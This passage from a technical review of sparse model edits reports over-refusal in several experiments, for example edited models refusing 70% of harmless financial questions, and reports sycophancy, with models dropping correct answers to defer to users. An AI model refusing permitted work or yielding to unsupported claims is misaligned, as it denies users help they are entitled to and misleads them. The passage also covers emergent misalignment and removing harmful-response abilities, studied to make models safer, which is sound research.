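The off-target results for two of the models were as follows.

| Measure | Llama-8B before | Llama-8B after | Qwen-14B before | Qwen-14B after |
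|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA accuracy | 68% | 64% | 69% | 65% |
| Mean accuracy, reasoning and language benchmarks | 63% | 58% | 66% | 62% |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 6.8 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Coherence of trivia answers (0–1) | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Quality of explanations of why a request is harmful (1–5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Harmless requests correctly judged harmless | 98% | 68% | 100% | 88% |
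| Refusals when asked to explain the harm | 50% | 100% | 1% | 99% |
| Refusals when asked whether a request is harmful | 2% | 18% | 0% | 91% |

The edit caused a modest but real decline on the general measures in the first four rows. Accuracy fell by 4 or 5 points, and perplexity rose by the equivalent of 0.04 nats per token in Llama and 0.07 in Qwen. The TriviaQA result may slightly understate the decline, because the researchers used that benchmark to choose p and q. Across their full set of benchmarks, which also covers mathematics, code and academic knowledge, scores dropped most on instruction following. When they read the outputs, they found that the edited models had become more cautious and refused too often.

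The last four rows cover behaviours much closer to the target, and the damage there was far greater. If used to screen requests, the edited Qwen model would refuse nine times out of ten. Orgad and colleagues argue that the models still understand harm, because they could explain and detect it fairly well once the researchers suppressed the refusals. (The quality and accuracy rows come from tests with refusals suppressed.) Even so, the edited Llama misjudged about a third of harmless requests. Liu and colleagues' definition of specificity counts any change in behaviour, so by that definition the extra refusals are damage even if the models still understand harm.

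The researchers expected this kind of spillover and tested for it with harmless questions about financial advice. Chat models learn to refuse some financial requests, such as help with insider trading, so these questions are close to what the edit targets. The edited Llama refused 70.1% of them, up from 2.3%, and gave a long answer to only 12.1%, down from 86.4%. The Qwen models still answered most of the questions, but Qwen-14B apologised first in 73% of cases and Qwen-32B in 46%, which neither had done before the edit.

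The edit generalised well across types of harm. Zeroing weights chosen using malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, even after the researchers removed examples that belonged to both categories. This fits Li and colleagues' argument that an edit with few degrees of freedom has to remove something its training examples have in common.

Orgad and colleagues also applied B-TAP to *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad advice makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. When they zeroed weights before this training, the models learned the bad advice as usual but gave fewer harmful answers on other subjects. The edits preserved most abilities, but one edit, whose target examples were about extreme sports, significantly lowered Qwen-14B's coding scores. A sparse edit can therefore damage an ability with no obvious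 connection to its target.

### Random and next-ranked weights

As a control, Orgad and colleagues zeroed random weights, matching the targeted edit in the number zeroed per matrix and roughly in their magnitudes. Across three random draws, neither harmfulness nor benchmark scores changed noticeably. The targeted edit therefore worked because of which weights it zeroed.

The stable benchmark scores don't show that the weights were well chosen, because random edits keep the scores stable too. The targeted edit did more off-target damage than the random ones, as expected, because it changed weights that affect the model's output, while most randomly selected weights don't.

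A more demanding control kept the top-ranked weights and zeroed the next q in the ranking. This also reduced harmful responses, but by less, and the gap was larger in the Qwen models. In Llama, zeroing the next-ranked weights also damaged instruction following more. In the Qwen models it did less damage, but it reduced harmful responses so much less that the trade-off was still worse. The ranking is therefore useful for more than identifying which weights matter.

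The chosen weights are few but spread across many layers. When the researchers zeroed only the chosen weights within a run of consecutive layers, they needed half of the layers to match the full effect in Llama, and even half wasn't enough in the Qwen models.

### Factual knowledge could not be removed separately

Orgad and colleagues then asked whether B-TAP could isolate any ability they chose. They scored each model's weights on its own answers to 1,000 TriviaQA questions, applied the same exclusion step, and tried many values of p and q. For each edit they measured factual accuracy and the harmfulness score.

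The method failed in all three models. As factual accuracy fell, the ability to produce harmful responses fell roughly in proportion. The researchers found no edit that removed much factual knowledge while leaving that ability intact, whereas edits aimed at harmful responses had spared most factual knowledge. They conclude that separability is a property of the behaviour being edited rather than a product of B-TAP, and suggest that factual recall may rely on basic language circuits that many other behaviours also use.

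This result is strong evidence that sparsity alone does not protect other abilities. The procedure was the same, including how it zeroed weights and the kind of protection it gave ordinary behaviour. If sparsity were enough, the procedure should have worked for facts too.

One weakness of the control is that the harmfulness score rewards specific, relevant information, so a model that has lost its factual knowledge should score lower even if the edit damaged nothing else. A measure that doesn't depend on facts, such as grammar or arithmetic, would have been a cleaner test. Factual knowledge is also a very broad target, so the experiment doesn't rule out a sparse edit that removes facts about one subject.

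Another experiment in the same paper avoids both problems, because it holds p and q fixed and changes only the target. With the settings from the harmful-response edit, Orgad and colleagues tried to remove Qwen-14B's ability to judge whether a request is harmful. TriviaQA accuracy fell only from 69% to 66%, and perplexity barely changed. But mean accuracy on the reasoning and language benchmarks fell from 66% to 51%, compared with 62% after the harmful-response edit. An edit aimed at explanations of harm, with the same settings, slightly raised that average.

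After the edit, the model answered "no" to almost every request it had to judge, harmful or not, so the edit may have removed its ability to answer "yes" rather than its ability to recognise harm. That could explain the 15-point drop in the benchmark average, because one of the six benchmarks, BoolQ, consists entirely of yes/no questions. In Llama, the researchers couldn't remove harm detection without also ruining factual accuracy and coherence.

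### Alignment training and separability

Separability also depends on how developers trained the model. Orgad and colleagues tried edits of many sizes on each model and recorded the largest reduction in harmfulness they could get without lowering TriviaQA accuracy by more than 5 points. They ran this test with refusals allowed and repeated it on the chat models with refusals disabled.

| Model | Reduction, refusals possible | Reduction, refusals disabled |
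|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, pretrained | 47.5% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 92.2% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, pretrained | 93.5% | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B, chat | 96.3% | 95.2% |
| Mistral-7B, pretrained | 18.3% | – |
| Mistral-7B, chat | 65.5% | 12.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B, pretrained | 37.1% | – |
| OLMo-3-7B, after training on example answers | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B, after preference training | 98.0% | 83.1% |
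| OLMo-3-7B, after reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 72.8% |

The second column of figures matters because an edit can lower harmfulness just by making the model refuse more. That seems to explain most of the result for Mistral's chat model, which had no explicit safety training, and much of the result for OLMo after training on example answers. OLMo's developers released copies of the model from each stage of training. In these copies, the reduction in harmfulness with refusals disabled more than doubled after preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones.

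Orgad and colleagues infer that alignment training first teaches a model to refuse and then concentrates the ability to generate harmful responses in a smaller, more separable set of weights. The pretrained Qwen model already refused or gave warnings in 48% of cases before any edit. They suspect that its pretraining data included alignment examples, which would explain why it looks like an exception.

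The evidence for this explanation is suggestive, and the researchers say it needs a controlled experiment. Each later OLMo copy had more training of every kind, and preference training may matter for reasons unrelated to safety. Results also varied with size in the Qwen family, with no separability at 1.5 billion weights, significant off-target damage at 7 billion, and the best results at 14 and 32 billion. An off-target result for one model therefore doesn't reliably predict the effects of the same edit in another.

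### Larger edits with the same method of attack

Most of these experiments don't show whether zeroing more weights would have done more damage, but a comparison by Orgad and colleagues comes closer. It used two edits that suppressed another safety-related behaviour to a similar degree, one of which zeroed about 2,600 times as many weights as the other. In Qwen-14B, the larger edit raised perplexity from 5.2 to 6.7 and lowered TriviaQA accuracy by 5 points. The smaller edit raised perplexity only to 5.3 and didn't lower accuracy. Llama showed a similar pattern on these two measures, although the smaller edit did more damage to its explanations of harm.

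This is some evidence for sparser edits. But the two methods scored weights on different examples, and the sets they chose in Llama barely overlapped. The smaller edit may have done less damage because its method chose better weights, rather than because it chose fewer.

In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) zeroed about 3% of a model's weights to stop unsafe responses, which is thousands of times the share that Orgad and colleagues zeroed. They score weights without gradients, multiplying each weight's size by the size of the activations it receives, and favour weights for which this product is large on unsafe responses relative to safe ones. They prune one component at a time and recompute the scores as they go.

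In Mistral-7B, the share of unsafe responses fell from 22.8% to 1.2%. The model's score on MT-Bench, a 10-point rating of its conversational answers, fell from 8.07 to 7.13, and refusals of harmless requests rose from 22.7% to 46.0%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the B-TAP results because the models and utility measures differ. However, extra refusals are the main side effect in both studies.

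Si and colleagues also tried zeroing 3% of the weights uniformly in a single pass. The MT-Bench score fell to 2.70, and 11.2% of responses were still unsafe. Two edits with about the same L0 count therefore left the model fairly usable or nearly useless, depending on which weights they zeroed and in what order.

### A thousand weights and deference to users

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad used B-TAP on a different behaviour, *factual sycophancy*, which is a model's tendency to give up a correct answer because the user believes something else. They zeroed exactly 1,000 weights in the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on the order of one weight in ten million.

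The target set had 512 multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly until the user suggested a wrong answer or doubted the right one. The preservation set combined 256 general instructions with 256 ordinary questions from the same sources as the target set. This version of B-TAP takes the absolute value of the preservation score on each example before averaging, so gains on some examples can't cancel out losses on others. It also ranks weights within each matrix before pooling them, which spreads the edit across the network roughly in proportion to matrix size.

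The edit reduced deference but did not eliminate it. On new questions with the same wording, Llama gave in to the user 37.5% of the time, down from 57.4%, while a random edit of the same size left the rate at 57.4%. Qwen's rate fell from 51.3% to 29.4%, compared with 50.8% after the random edit. Deference also fell with other phrasings and on a dataset not used to choose the weights. When users pushed back after Llama had already answered, for example, the rate fell from 84.7% to 48.6%. The effect of these 1,000 weights was therefore not limited to quirks of the target examples.

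Accuracy on the off-target tests, in percent, changed much less.

| Test | Llama original | Llama edited | Llama random | Qwen original | Qwen edited | Qwen random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (reading comprehension) | 85.0 | 84.4 | 85.0 | 82.2 | 82.6 | 82.8 |
| RTE (logical entailment) | 53.1 | 53.1 | 53.1 | 52.7 | 52.7 | 52.7 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 74.2 | 73.4 | 74.4 | 72.4 | 73.2 | 73.0 |
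| WinoGrande (pronoun resolution) | 66.2 | 66.6 | 67.2 | 58.8 | 58.2 | 58.2 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 77.6 | 74.4 | 77.4 | 84.8 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 57.0 | 57.7 | 57.1 | 67.9 | 64.3 | 67.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 46.4 | 47.8 | 47.0 | 45.6 | 43.9 | 43.9 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 62.4 | 61.6 | 63.2 | 39.6 | 40.2 | 40.0 |
| SST-2, arbitrary labels | 90.0 | 88.0 | 90.0 | 62.0 | 68.0 | 63.0 |
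| AG News, arbitrary labels | 42.0 | 43.0 | 44.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 35.0 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 64.0 | 64.6 | 61.6 | 40.9 | 37.2 | 41.5 |
| MBPP+ (code) | 59.8 | 58.7 | 60.3 | 46.8 | 45.0 | 46.6 |

The targeted edit lowered average accuracy across the twelve tests by 0.4 points in Llama and barely changed it in Qwen. The random edits moved individual scores by up to 2.4 points, which gives a rough idea of the noise. A few of the targeted edit's losses are larger than that and could be real, such as 3.2 points on OpenBookQA in Llama and 3.6 points on MMLU in Qwen. We can learn very little from the RTE results, because both models were barely above chance before the edit.

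The two tests with arbitrary labels replace category names such as "positive" with meaningless words, so the model has to work out what each word stands for from a few examples in the prompt. The edited models did about as well on these tests as before, so they could still learn from their prompts in general.

The researchers also tried *activation steering*, a usually dense edit that adds a fixed vector to the residual stream at one layer. It lowered Llama's deference only from 57.4% to 55.0%, but cut TriviaQA accuracy from 62.4% to 21.6%. Comparing these results with the sparse edit's much better ones isn't a fair test of sparsity, because the researchers chose the steering layer and strength only for their effect on the target, while B-TAP had a preservation set.

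### The ability that the benchmarks missed

On these tests alone, this would look like one of the cleanest sparse edits so far, but the researchers also checked whether the edited models would still accept a correction from a credible source, such as a textbook, an expert or a lookup tool. A good model should do this, and neither the target set nor the preservation set contained examples of it.

They measured how far each claim moved the model in *log-odds*, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of an answer. A larger number means the model moved further in the direction the claim supported.

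| Claim in the prompt | Llama original | Llama edited | Qwen original | Qwen edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asserts a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source asserts a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| Reliable source asserts the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |
| Reliable source doubts the model's wrong answer | 1.84 | 1.57 | 17.20 | 11.29 |

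Before the edit, a reliable source that asserted the right answer multiplied the odds Llama gave to that answer by about 460. Afterwards it multiplied them by about 17, a 53% fall in log-odds. The influence of a user's wrong answer, which the researchers wanted to reduce, fell by only 35%. On this measure, the edit weakened a useful ability in Llama more than it weakened the target behaviour. In Qwen, the useful ability fell by 25% and the target behaviour by 42%. The edited models also changed fewer wrong answers to right ones in nearly every condition, so the loss showed in their final answers too.

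Shapira and colleagues explain this by arguing that factual sycophancy is part of a more general behaviour, in which models revise their answers in response to claims in the prompt. This is usually helpful, but it becomes sycophancy when a model gives an unsupported claim too much weight. On this view, helpful revision and sycophancy share much of the same machinery, so an edit that weakens one will tend to weaken the other.

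To test this, they selected 1,000 weights again using only claims from reliable sources, with no user opinions in the prompts. The new set shared 38.8% of its weights with the sycophancy set in Llama and 30.2% in Qwen. Reselecting the sycophancy weights with fresh examples gave overlaps of about 85% and 70%, so the two behaviours don't use identical weights. But an overlap of about a third is far above the 1% or less that the sycophancy set shared with weights chosen for factual recall.

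Low overlap alone wouldn't have shown that the useful ability was preserved. Orgad and colleagues found that the weights for refusing, explaining, detecting and producing harmful content hardly overlapped, yet zeroing one set could still affect the other behaviours.

The trade-off also occurs without sparse edits. In tests on unedited models, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When a credible source made the suggestion, the rates were 27% and 98%. Half of the suggestions in this test were correct, so Opus 5, which resisted users more, also rejected many valid corrections. Instructions to be less agreeable and activation steering both tended to lower both rates.

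One remedy would be to add corrections from reliable sources to the preservation set. B-TAP would then leave alone many of the weights that the two behaviours share, but the edit might also have much less effect on sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues think separating the two behaviours will probably take targeted training, and they regard it as an open problem.

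## Evidence from masks over neurons, attention heads and connections

Editors can apply the same sparsity limits to larger parts of a model, such as neurons, attention heads and the connections between them. A model has far fewer of these parts than weights, so one mask can cover them all, and gradient descent can train that mask directly.

### Cutting connections to make GPT-2 less toxic

Li and colleagues tried this in 2023 on GPT-2 Small. The model is tiny by current standards and the experiment is now mainly of historical interest, but its results show how much the assessment of a sparse edit depends on the metric used.

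Their toxic examples were posts from a 4chan message board that an automatic classifier had scored above 0.9 for toxicity. The preservation set was 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. They trained a mask over all 11,611 connections with an L1-type penalty on the total amount of ablation. They increased the penalty during training so that the mask could find effective cuts before it had to drop the unnecessary ones. After rounding, the mask cut 12 connections, replacing each signal with zero. The penalty formula in the paper sums the entries for connections that stay, which would reward cuts, but the text describes the opposite, so this is probably a misprint. A second mask, which replaced signals with their average values, cut 84 connections.

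They compared these with two dense edits. Joint fine-tuning trained all the weights to lower the loss on ordinary text and raise it on toxic text. Task arithmetic trained a copy of the model on the toxic examples, then subtracted the resulting weight changes from the original weights.

| Model | Toxicity after the worst prompts (0–1) | Loss on toxic text | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text after a toxic passage |
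|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.944 | 4.954 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| 12 connections cut | 0.567 | 5.027 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 connections cut | 0.441 | 4.895 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.631 | 5.357 | 4.427 | 4.731 |
| Joint fine-tuning | 0.008 | 11.817 | 4.240 | 7.402 |

The 12 cuts did very little off-target damage. They raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.016 nats per token (a 1.6% rise in perplexity) and the loss after a toxic passage by even less. Joint fine-tuning removed almost all toxicity and slightly lowered the loss on ordinary text, but it raised the loss after a toxic passage by 2.8 nats, which made perplexity about 16 times higher.

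The sparse edit also did much less to the target, however. The worst prompts are those where the original model's continuation scored above 0.9, and if the continuations were sampled at random, a second sample from the unedited model would probably have scored lower too. The average over all toxic prompts avoids this problem, and it fell only from 0.453 to 0.328. (With 84 cuts it fell to 0.280.)

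The 12 cuts barely changed the loss on toxic text, raising it from 4.435 to 4.486 on the passages that the original model predicted best. Li and colleagues define removing a behaviour as raising the model's loss on it above a chosen level, and they treat a loss below 5 as low, so the edit falls short of their definition. The edited model writes less toxic text but still predicts it nearly as well as before. The 84 cuts lowered the loss on toxic text across the full set.

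Task arithmetic is a fairer comparison than joint fine-tuning, because it reduced toxicity by about as much as the 12 cuts did. It raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.163 nats, ten times as much as the cuts. This is reasonable evidence for the sparse edit, although task arithmetic has no preservation term. Task arithmetic also raised the loss on toxic text by 0.40 nats, compared with 0.07 for the cuts, so the paper is wrong to claim that the cuts beat it on every measure.

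Cutting more connections didn't do more damage. The edit with 84 cuts reduced toxicity further than the edit with 12, and it improved both losses on ordinary text. Replacing connections with average values may do less damage than replacing them with zeros, so we can't attribute the difference to the number of cuts. Neither edit was compared with random cuts.

A smaller experiment in the same paper came much closer to removal. Li and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to classify handwritten digits, then used 30 examples of one digit, such as a 3, to make it fail on that digit. They first merged the ten digits into five pairs with one label each, so that the mask couldn't succeed by cutting everything that led to the label for 3. The penalty for each connection was the square root of the amount ablated. An L1 penalty is the same for half-cutting two connections as for fully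 cutting one, but here the penalty is 2 × √0.5 ≈ 1.41 for half-cutting two and 1 for fully cutting one, so it favors fully cutting one.

The final mask removed about 400 of 38,000 connections. Accuracy on new 3s fell from nearly perfect to 21%, about chance level with five labels. Accuracy on the other digits fell from 99% to 97%, which means three times as many errors. The 97% is an average, so the loss could be bigger on the digit that shares a label with 3.

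### Training only the components that help with mathematics

A mask can also choose which parts of a model to strengthen. Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, used one to improve four chat models with 2 to 13 billion weights on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school-level word problems built from templates with varying names and numbers. Their method has three steps:

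1. Collect a correct and an incorrect solution to each problem from the model itself, and find the token where the incorrect one goes wrong. To do this, they give the model longer and longer pieces of a solution and let it finish, until the final answer changes. In one problem about absent pupils, the model reached the right answer if it continued "6 girls were absent, but" with "the", and the wrong answer if it continued with "no".
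2. Train a mask over the attention heads and MLP neurons, where an entry of 1 doubles the part's output. The loss is −(score of the good token − score of the bad token) + λ Σ mᵢ, so the L1 penalty drops parts that don't help enough.
3. Undo the doubling and train only the weights of the selected parts, for up to 50 steps, to favour the good tokens. Keep the version that does best on a separate set of word problems.

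L1 only selects the parts to change, and a later step sets the size of the changes, so shrinkage doesn't weaken the final edit. No step includes a preservation set, so only the mask and the short training run protect other abilities.

Prakash and colleagues repeated the training without the mask, so every component could change. This gave them a denser edit with the same data and loss, which most studies of sparse edits lack. They also trained low-rank adapters on ordinary solutions to the problems. The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

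| Model | Edit | GSM-Symbolic | MMLU humanities | MMLU STEM | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Mask (0.17% of parts) | +7.4 | +0.2 | +0.8 | +2.0 | −0.3 |
| | No mask | +6.8 | +0.2 | +0.7 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| | Adapter | +4.3 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +1.9 | −0.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Mask (1.59%) | +11.4 | 0.0 | +0.3 | +1.3 | +0.1 |
| | No mask | +12.1 | +0.3 | +0.6 | +1.6 | +0.7 |
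| | Adapter | +16.8 | −1.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −2.0 |
| OLMo-2-13B | Mask (0.44%) | +4.4 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| | No mask | +4.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| | Adapter | +5.5 | +0.4 | +0.2 | +1.7 | +0.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Mask (0.25%) | +5.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| | No mask | +6.7 | +0.4 | +0.2 | −0.6 | +2.0 |
| | Adapter | +0.7 | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 | −0.2 |

The masked and unmasked edits both preserved the other abilities well on these tests, with a largest drop of 0.6 points in each case. Their gains on the target were within 1.2 points of each other, so these benchmarks give no evidence that sparsity protected the other abilities. The adapters had the largest drops, of 1 and 2 points, in the model where they also had the largest gain. The paper doesn't compare the method with conventional fine-tuning of all the weights.

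One result does favour the mask. Prakash and colleagues also tried a way to find the decisive token that needs less compute, which takes the first place where the two solutions differ. In Gemma-2-9B, this gave gains of 4.1 points with the mask and 4.2 without, but TriviaQA accuracy fell by 0.4 points with the mask and by 4.0 without. In Gemma-2-2B, the unmasked edit also did more off-target damage, but it was a much stronger edit, improving the target by 9.1 points against 2.9 with the mask. The two OLMo models showed no comparable difference. This is weak evidence for the mask, because it is one clear case out of eight and each test used a single updated model.

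The benchmarks may also be too insensitive to show a difference. When the researchers trained an adapter for OLMo-2-7B with the highest learning rate they tried, its accuracy on the word problems in GSM-Symbolic fell from 73.9% to 44.2%. Scores on the four tests meant to detect side effects changed little, with both MMLU scores rising slightly, TriviaQA rising by 1.6 points and TruthfulQA falling by 2.1. These tests would probably also miss similar harm if an edit damaged another skill that requires long written answers.

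The training and test problems use different names and numbers but come from the same 100 templates, so the results don't show whether the edited models improved on new kinds of problem.

The share of components edited understates how much of the model is edited. The paper's abstract says that the method changes "as little as 1.59%" of components, but this is the largest share in its results, and the others range from 0.13% to 0.92%. These figures count a neuron and an attention head as one component each. Gemma-2-2B has about 240,000 neurons and only 416 heads, counting query, key and value heads separately as the mask does. On average, the mask selected about 316 of those heads, or three quarters, which alone hold about 186 million weights, roughly 7% of the model. In Gemma-2-9B, the 0.17% of components selected includes about half of the heads.

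### Eight sites and no other protection

Zhang sets an explicit L0 budget instead of using an L1 penalty. In the main experiments, an edit could shift the activations of at most eight attention heads, selected by Driver-OMP (the matching pursuit procedure described earlier), Coverage-Driver, or a simple top-k ranking.

Zhang tested edits on multiple-choice questions and refusals without the energy limit or the off-target penalty described earlier, keeping only a squared penalty on the strengths. The results therefore show how a small support affects preservation when nothing else protects other behaviour.

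The multiple-choice edits were meant to make Qwen3-4B respond to a question with two options swapped as it would to the original. The sentiment edits made GPT-2 Small favour positive words, and the refusal edits made Qwen3-1.7B favour words that open a refusal, such as "Sorry", over words like "Sure". To measure off-target change, Zhang computed the KL divergence for the next token on 32 MMLU questions, half from the humanities and half from science and technology. The threshold for acceptable change was 0.001 nats.

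| Target task | Heads available | Driver-OMP | Coverage-Driver | Top-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, humanities | 1,152 | 0.497 | 0.110 | 0.115 |
| Multiple choice, STEM | 1,152 | 0.582 | 0.128 | 0.119 |
| Sentiment | 144 | 0.0055 | 0.0110 | 0.0116 |
| Refusal | 448 | 0.0011 | 0.0087 | 0.0080 |

On the multiple-choice tasks, mean KL was between 110 and 582 times the threshold. No selection method met the threshold in any of the eight runs, either on these tasks or on sentiment. Driver-OMP's refusal edits did best, meeting it in four of eight runs.

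Driver-OMP's high KL averages on multiple choice come from a few extreme cases. Its median KL was about 0.05 nats, similar to that of the other two methods, but it reached 17.7 nats on one question. Its edits also changed the target less accurately than the others, so the more elaborate search did worse than a simple ranking on both average KL and target accuracy.

The multiple-choice figures overstate the damage to unrelated abilities because the off-target questions are also multiple-choice. Zhang computed the direction of the push for each one from the question and a copy with its options swapped, just as for the target questions. Part of the KL must therefore be the target effect appearing on new questions. The test still shows that eight of the 1,152 heads are enough to change the output a great deal.

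The sentiment and refusal edits are a better test of off-target change, because MMLU questions have little to do with either behaviour. These edits caused far less off-target change, but they also had far less effect on the target behaviours. On new prompts, the refusal edits left an error of 77% to 93% of the requested change. An edit to a single head had a mean KL of only 0.0000005, but it met no more targets than the unedited model.

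The refusal measure is also weak evidence about actual refusals. When Zhang let the model generate 16 tokens, every response was still in the reasoning the model writes before its answer, so we don't know whether the edits changed its final answers.

Zhang also found that edits that worked on multiple-choice questions didn't carry over to new ones. In a separate experiment, the candidate sites were whole attention layers, MLPs and points in the residual stream. Zhang chose sites using 16 questions and tested them on another 16. Driver-OMP's edits achieved about 99% of the requested average change when the chosen sites stayed the same but the strengths and directions came from the new questions. They achieved about 2% when the sites, strengths and directions all came from the original questions.

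The frozen edits use an average of the directions from the first 16 questions. Averaging probably fails because the positions of the correct and incorrect options vary between questions, so the directions largely cancel out. In another test on STEM questions, strengthening a frozen edit moved the model steadily towards the target in four of eight runs and steadily away from it in the rest. Sentiment edits transferred better on average, presumably because "more positive" means the same thing on every prompt, but they still missed the target badly on individual prompts.

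Random sites achieved about 75% of the requested change on average when their strengths were refitted to the new questions, though this varied widely between runs. With everything frozen, they achieved 2% to 4%, as little as the chosen sites did. Much of the apparent success therefore came from fitting the edit to questions whose correct answers were already known. Zhang didn't run random sites through the off-target test, so the KL figures have no size-matched control.

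### Choosing the number of units by testing

Researchers can also choose how many parts to edit by experiment. In *SWEET*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a range of shares of parts to edit and kept the one with the best combined accuracy on the target problems and the problems where they wanted to preserve accuracy.

Their target behaviour is distraction. Adding an irrelevant detail to a mathematics problem often makes reasoning models fail it, even when they can otherwise solve it. For each model, the researchers took 20 such problems and compared the model's activations with and without the distraction, which gave two directions in the residual stream at each layer. One captures the model's reaction at the tokens where the distraction matters most, and the other captures differences averaged over the whole response, such as repeated doubts.

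They then ranked neurons and attention heads by how strongly they push along these directions, and removed that part of each selected unit's output. For a unit with output weights W and a direction d of length 1, the edit is

W′ = W − d(dᵀW).

If a unit writes (3, 4) and the unwanted direction is (1, 0), the edited unit writes (0, 4). The rest of its output stays the same, so editing a unit this way changes it much less than ablating it would.

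Fu and colleagues chose the share of units by scoring each setting on the average of its accuracies on distracting problems and on the originals. Narrowing the gap between the two by lowering accuracy on the originals would therefore reduce a setting's score. To find one setting for all five models, they calculated how far each setting fell below each model's best score and chose the one with the smallest average shortfall.

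The chosen edit wasn't very sparse. It changes the top 25% of the neurons that push in the unwanted direction on average, and all of the heads that do. If about half of all units push that way, the edit changes an eighth of the neurons and half of the heads. Calibration selected the largest share of heads the method allows, even though half of the score was for preserving accuracy on ordinary problems. A smaller share might still have preserved more accuracy and fixed less, because the score combines the two.

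Across five models and five mathematics benchmarks, the edit raised accuracy by an average of 11.8 points on distracting problems and 2 points on the originals. The averages for the two models with detailed results follow.

| Edit | 32B, distracting | 32B, original | 8B, distracting | 8B, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.4% | 75.4% | 46.1% | 60.0% |
| Activation steering | 70.5% | 75.5% | 52.7% | 63.2% |
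| Neurons only | 72.5% | 74.1% | 59.0% | 62.4% |
| Heads only | 72.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 65.6% |
| Neurons and heads | 75.7% | 78.1% | 61.5% | 63.3% |

The full edit lowered accuracy on the original GSM-Symbolic problems from 87.5% to 87.1% in the 32-billion-weight model and from 73.5% to 71.3% in the 8-billion-weight one, although it raised accuracy on the other four benchmarks. Editing only the neurons in the larger model caused larger drops, to 85.8% on GSM-Symbolic and from 54.4% to 47.8% on AIME, a set of hard competition problems. The AIME scores are consistent with a test of 90 problems, which would make the drop six problems.

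Adding the head edits to the neuron edits raised accuracy on the original problems in both models, so the larger edit preserved more than the smaller one. Adding the neuron edits to the head edits raised accuracy in the larger model but lowered it by 2.3 points in the smaller one. The function of the edited units matters more here than their number. Activation steering, which is usually dense, didn't lower average accuracy on the original problems either, but it fixed fewer of the distracting problems.

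The improvement on the original problems is welcome, but it is still an off-target change. It may occur because the edited models waste less time on doubts and so reach the 16,384-token limit less often.

All five benchmarks in this comparison are mathematical, so the "off-target" tests measure the same skill without the distraction. A more demanding test would use problems where an odd-looking detail does matter, or where the model's first approach is wrong and should be reconsidered. An edit that suppresses both attention to odd details and reconsideration could easily reduce accuracy on these problems.

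### Comparing the edits

The four methods differ in what they count as one part, and also in what they use to protect other behaviour besides sparsity.

| Study | Parts edited | Penalty or limit | Share edited | Other protection | Off-target measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Connections between heads and MLPs | L1-type penalty on a mask | 0.1% or 0.7% | Loss on web text in the training objective | Loss on ordinary text, with and without a toxic passage first |
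| Prakash and colleagues | Heads and neurons | L1 penalty on a mask | 0.13% to 1.59% | None, apart from short training | Accuracy on MMLU, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA |
| Zhang | Activations of heads | L0 budget of eight | At most 0.7% (multiple choice), 1.8% (refusal) or 5.6% (sentiment) | None on multiple choice or refusal, apart from a squared penalty on strengths | KL on 32 MMLU questions |
| Fu and colleagues | Output weights of heads and neurons | Share chosen by calibration | Top 25% of neurons and all heads that push in the unwanted direction | Accuracy on original problems in the calibration score | Accuracy on mathematics problems without distractions |

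Prakash and colleagues report almost no side effects and Zhang reports large ones, though neither study used a preservation set. The two studies made very different edits and used very different measures of side effects. If Prakash and colleagues had measured KL for their masked and unmasked edits, they might have found a difference that the benchmarks missed.

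## Evidence from editing sparse autoencoder features

Neurons and attention heads are awkward to edit because, under superposition, many of them serve several behaviours at once. Sparse autoencoders let editors target features instead, and a feature that is active only on text about viruses seems safer to change than a neuron that also responds to unrelated text. But changing a single feature can still do a lot of damage. The amount depends heavily on the size of the change and on how many inputs it affects.

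### L0 and L1 in the autoencoder's training

The encoder half of a sparse autoencoder turns an activation h into a strength fᵢ for each of many thousands of features, nearly all of them zero. The decoder half then rebuilds the activation from the features' directions vᵢ:

h = ĥ + ε, where ĥ = Σ fᵢvᵢ + b.

Here b is a constant and ε is the *reconstruction error*, the part of the activation that the autoencoder misses. Training has to keep both the error and the number of active features small. Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, give the traditional loss, which uses an L1 penalty:

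‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁.

The L1 penalty shrinks the feature strengths, as L1 penalties generally do. For example, if an activation is exactly 5 times one feature's direction, which has length 1, and λ = 1, the best strength is 4.5, which leaves a reconstruction error of 0.5. Training could also lower the penalty without making anything sparser by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction, so developers usually fix the lengths.

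Newer designs avoid the shrinkage by controlling the count:

- **Gated** autoencoders use a separate gate to decide whether a feature is active. The L1 penalty applies to the gate, so it doesn't shrink the strength directly.
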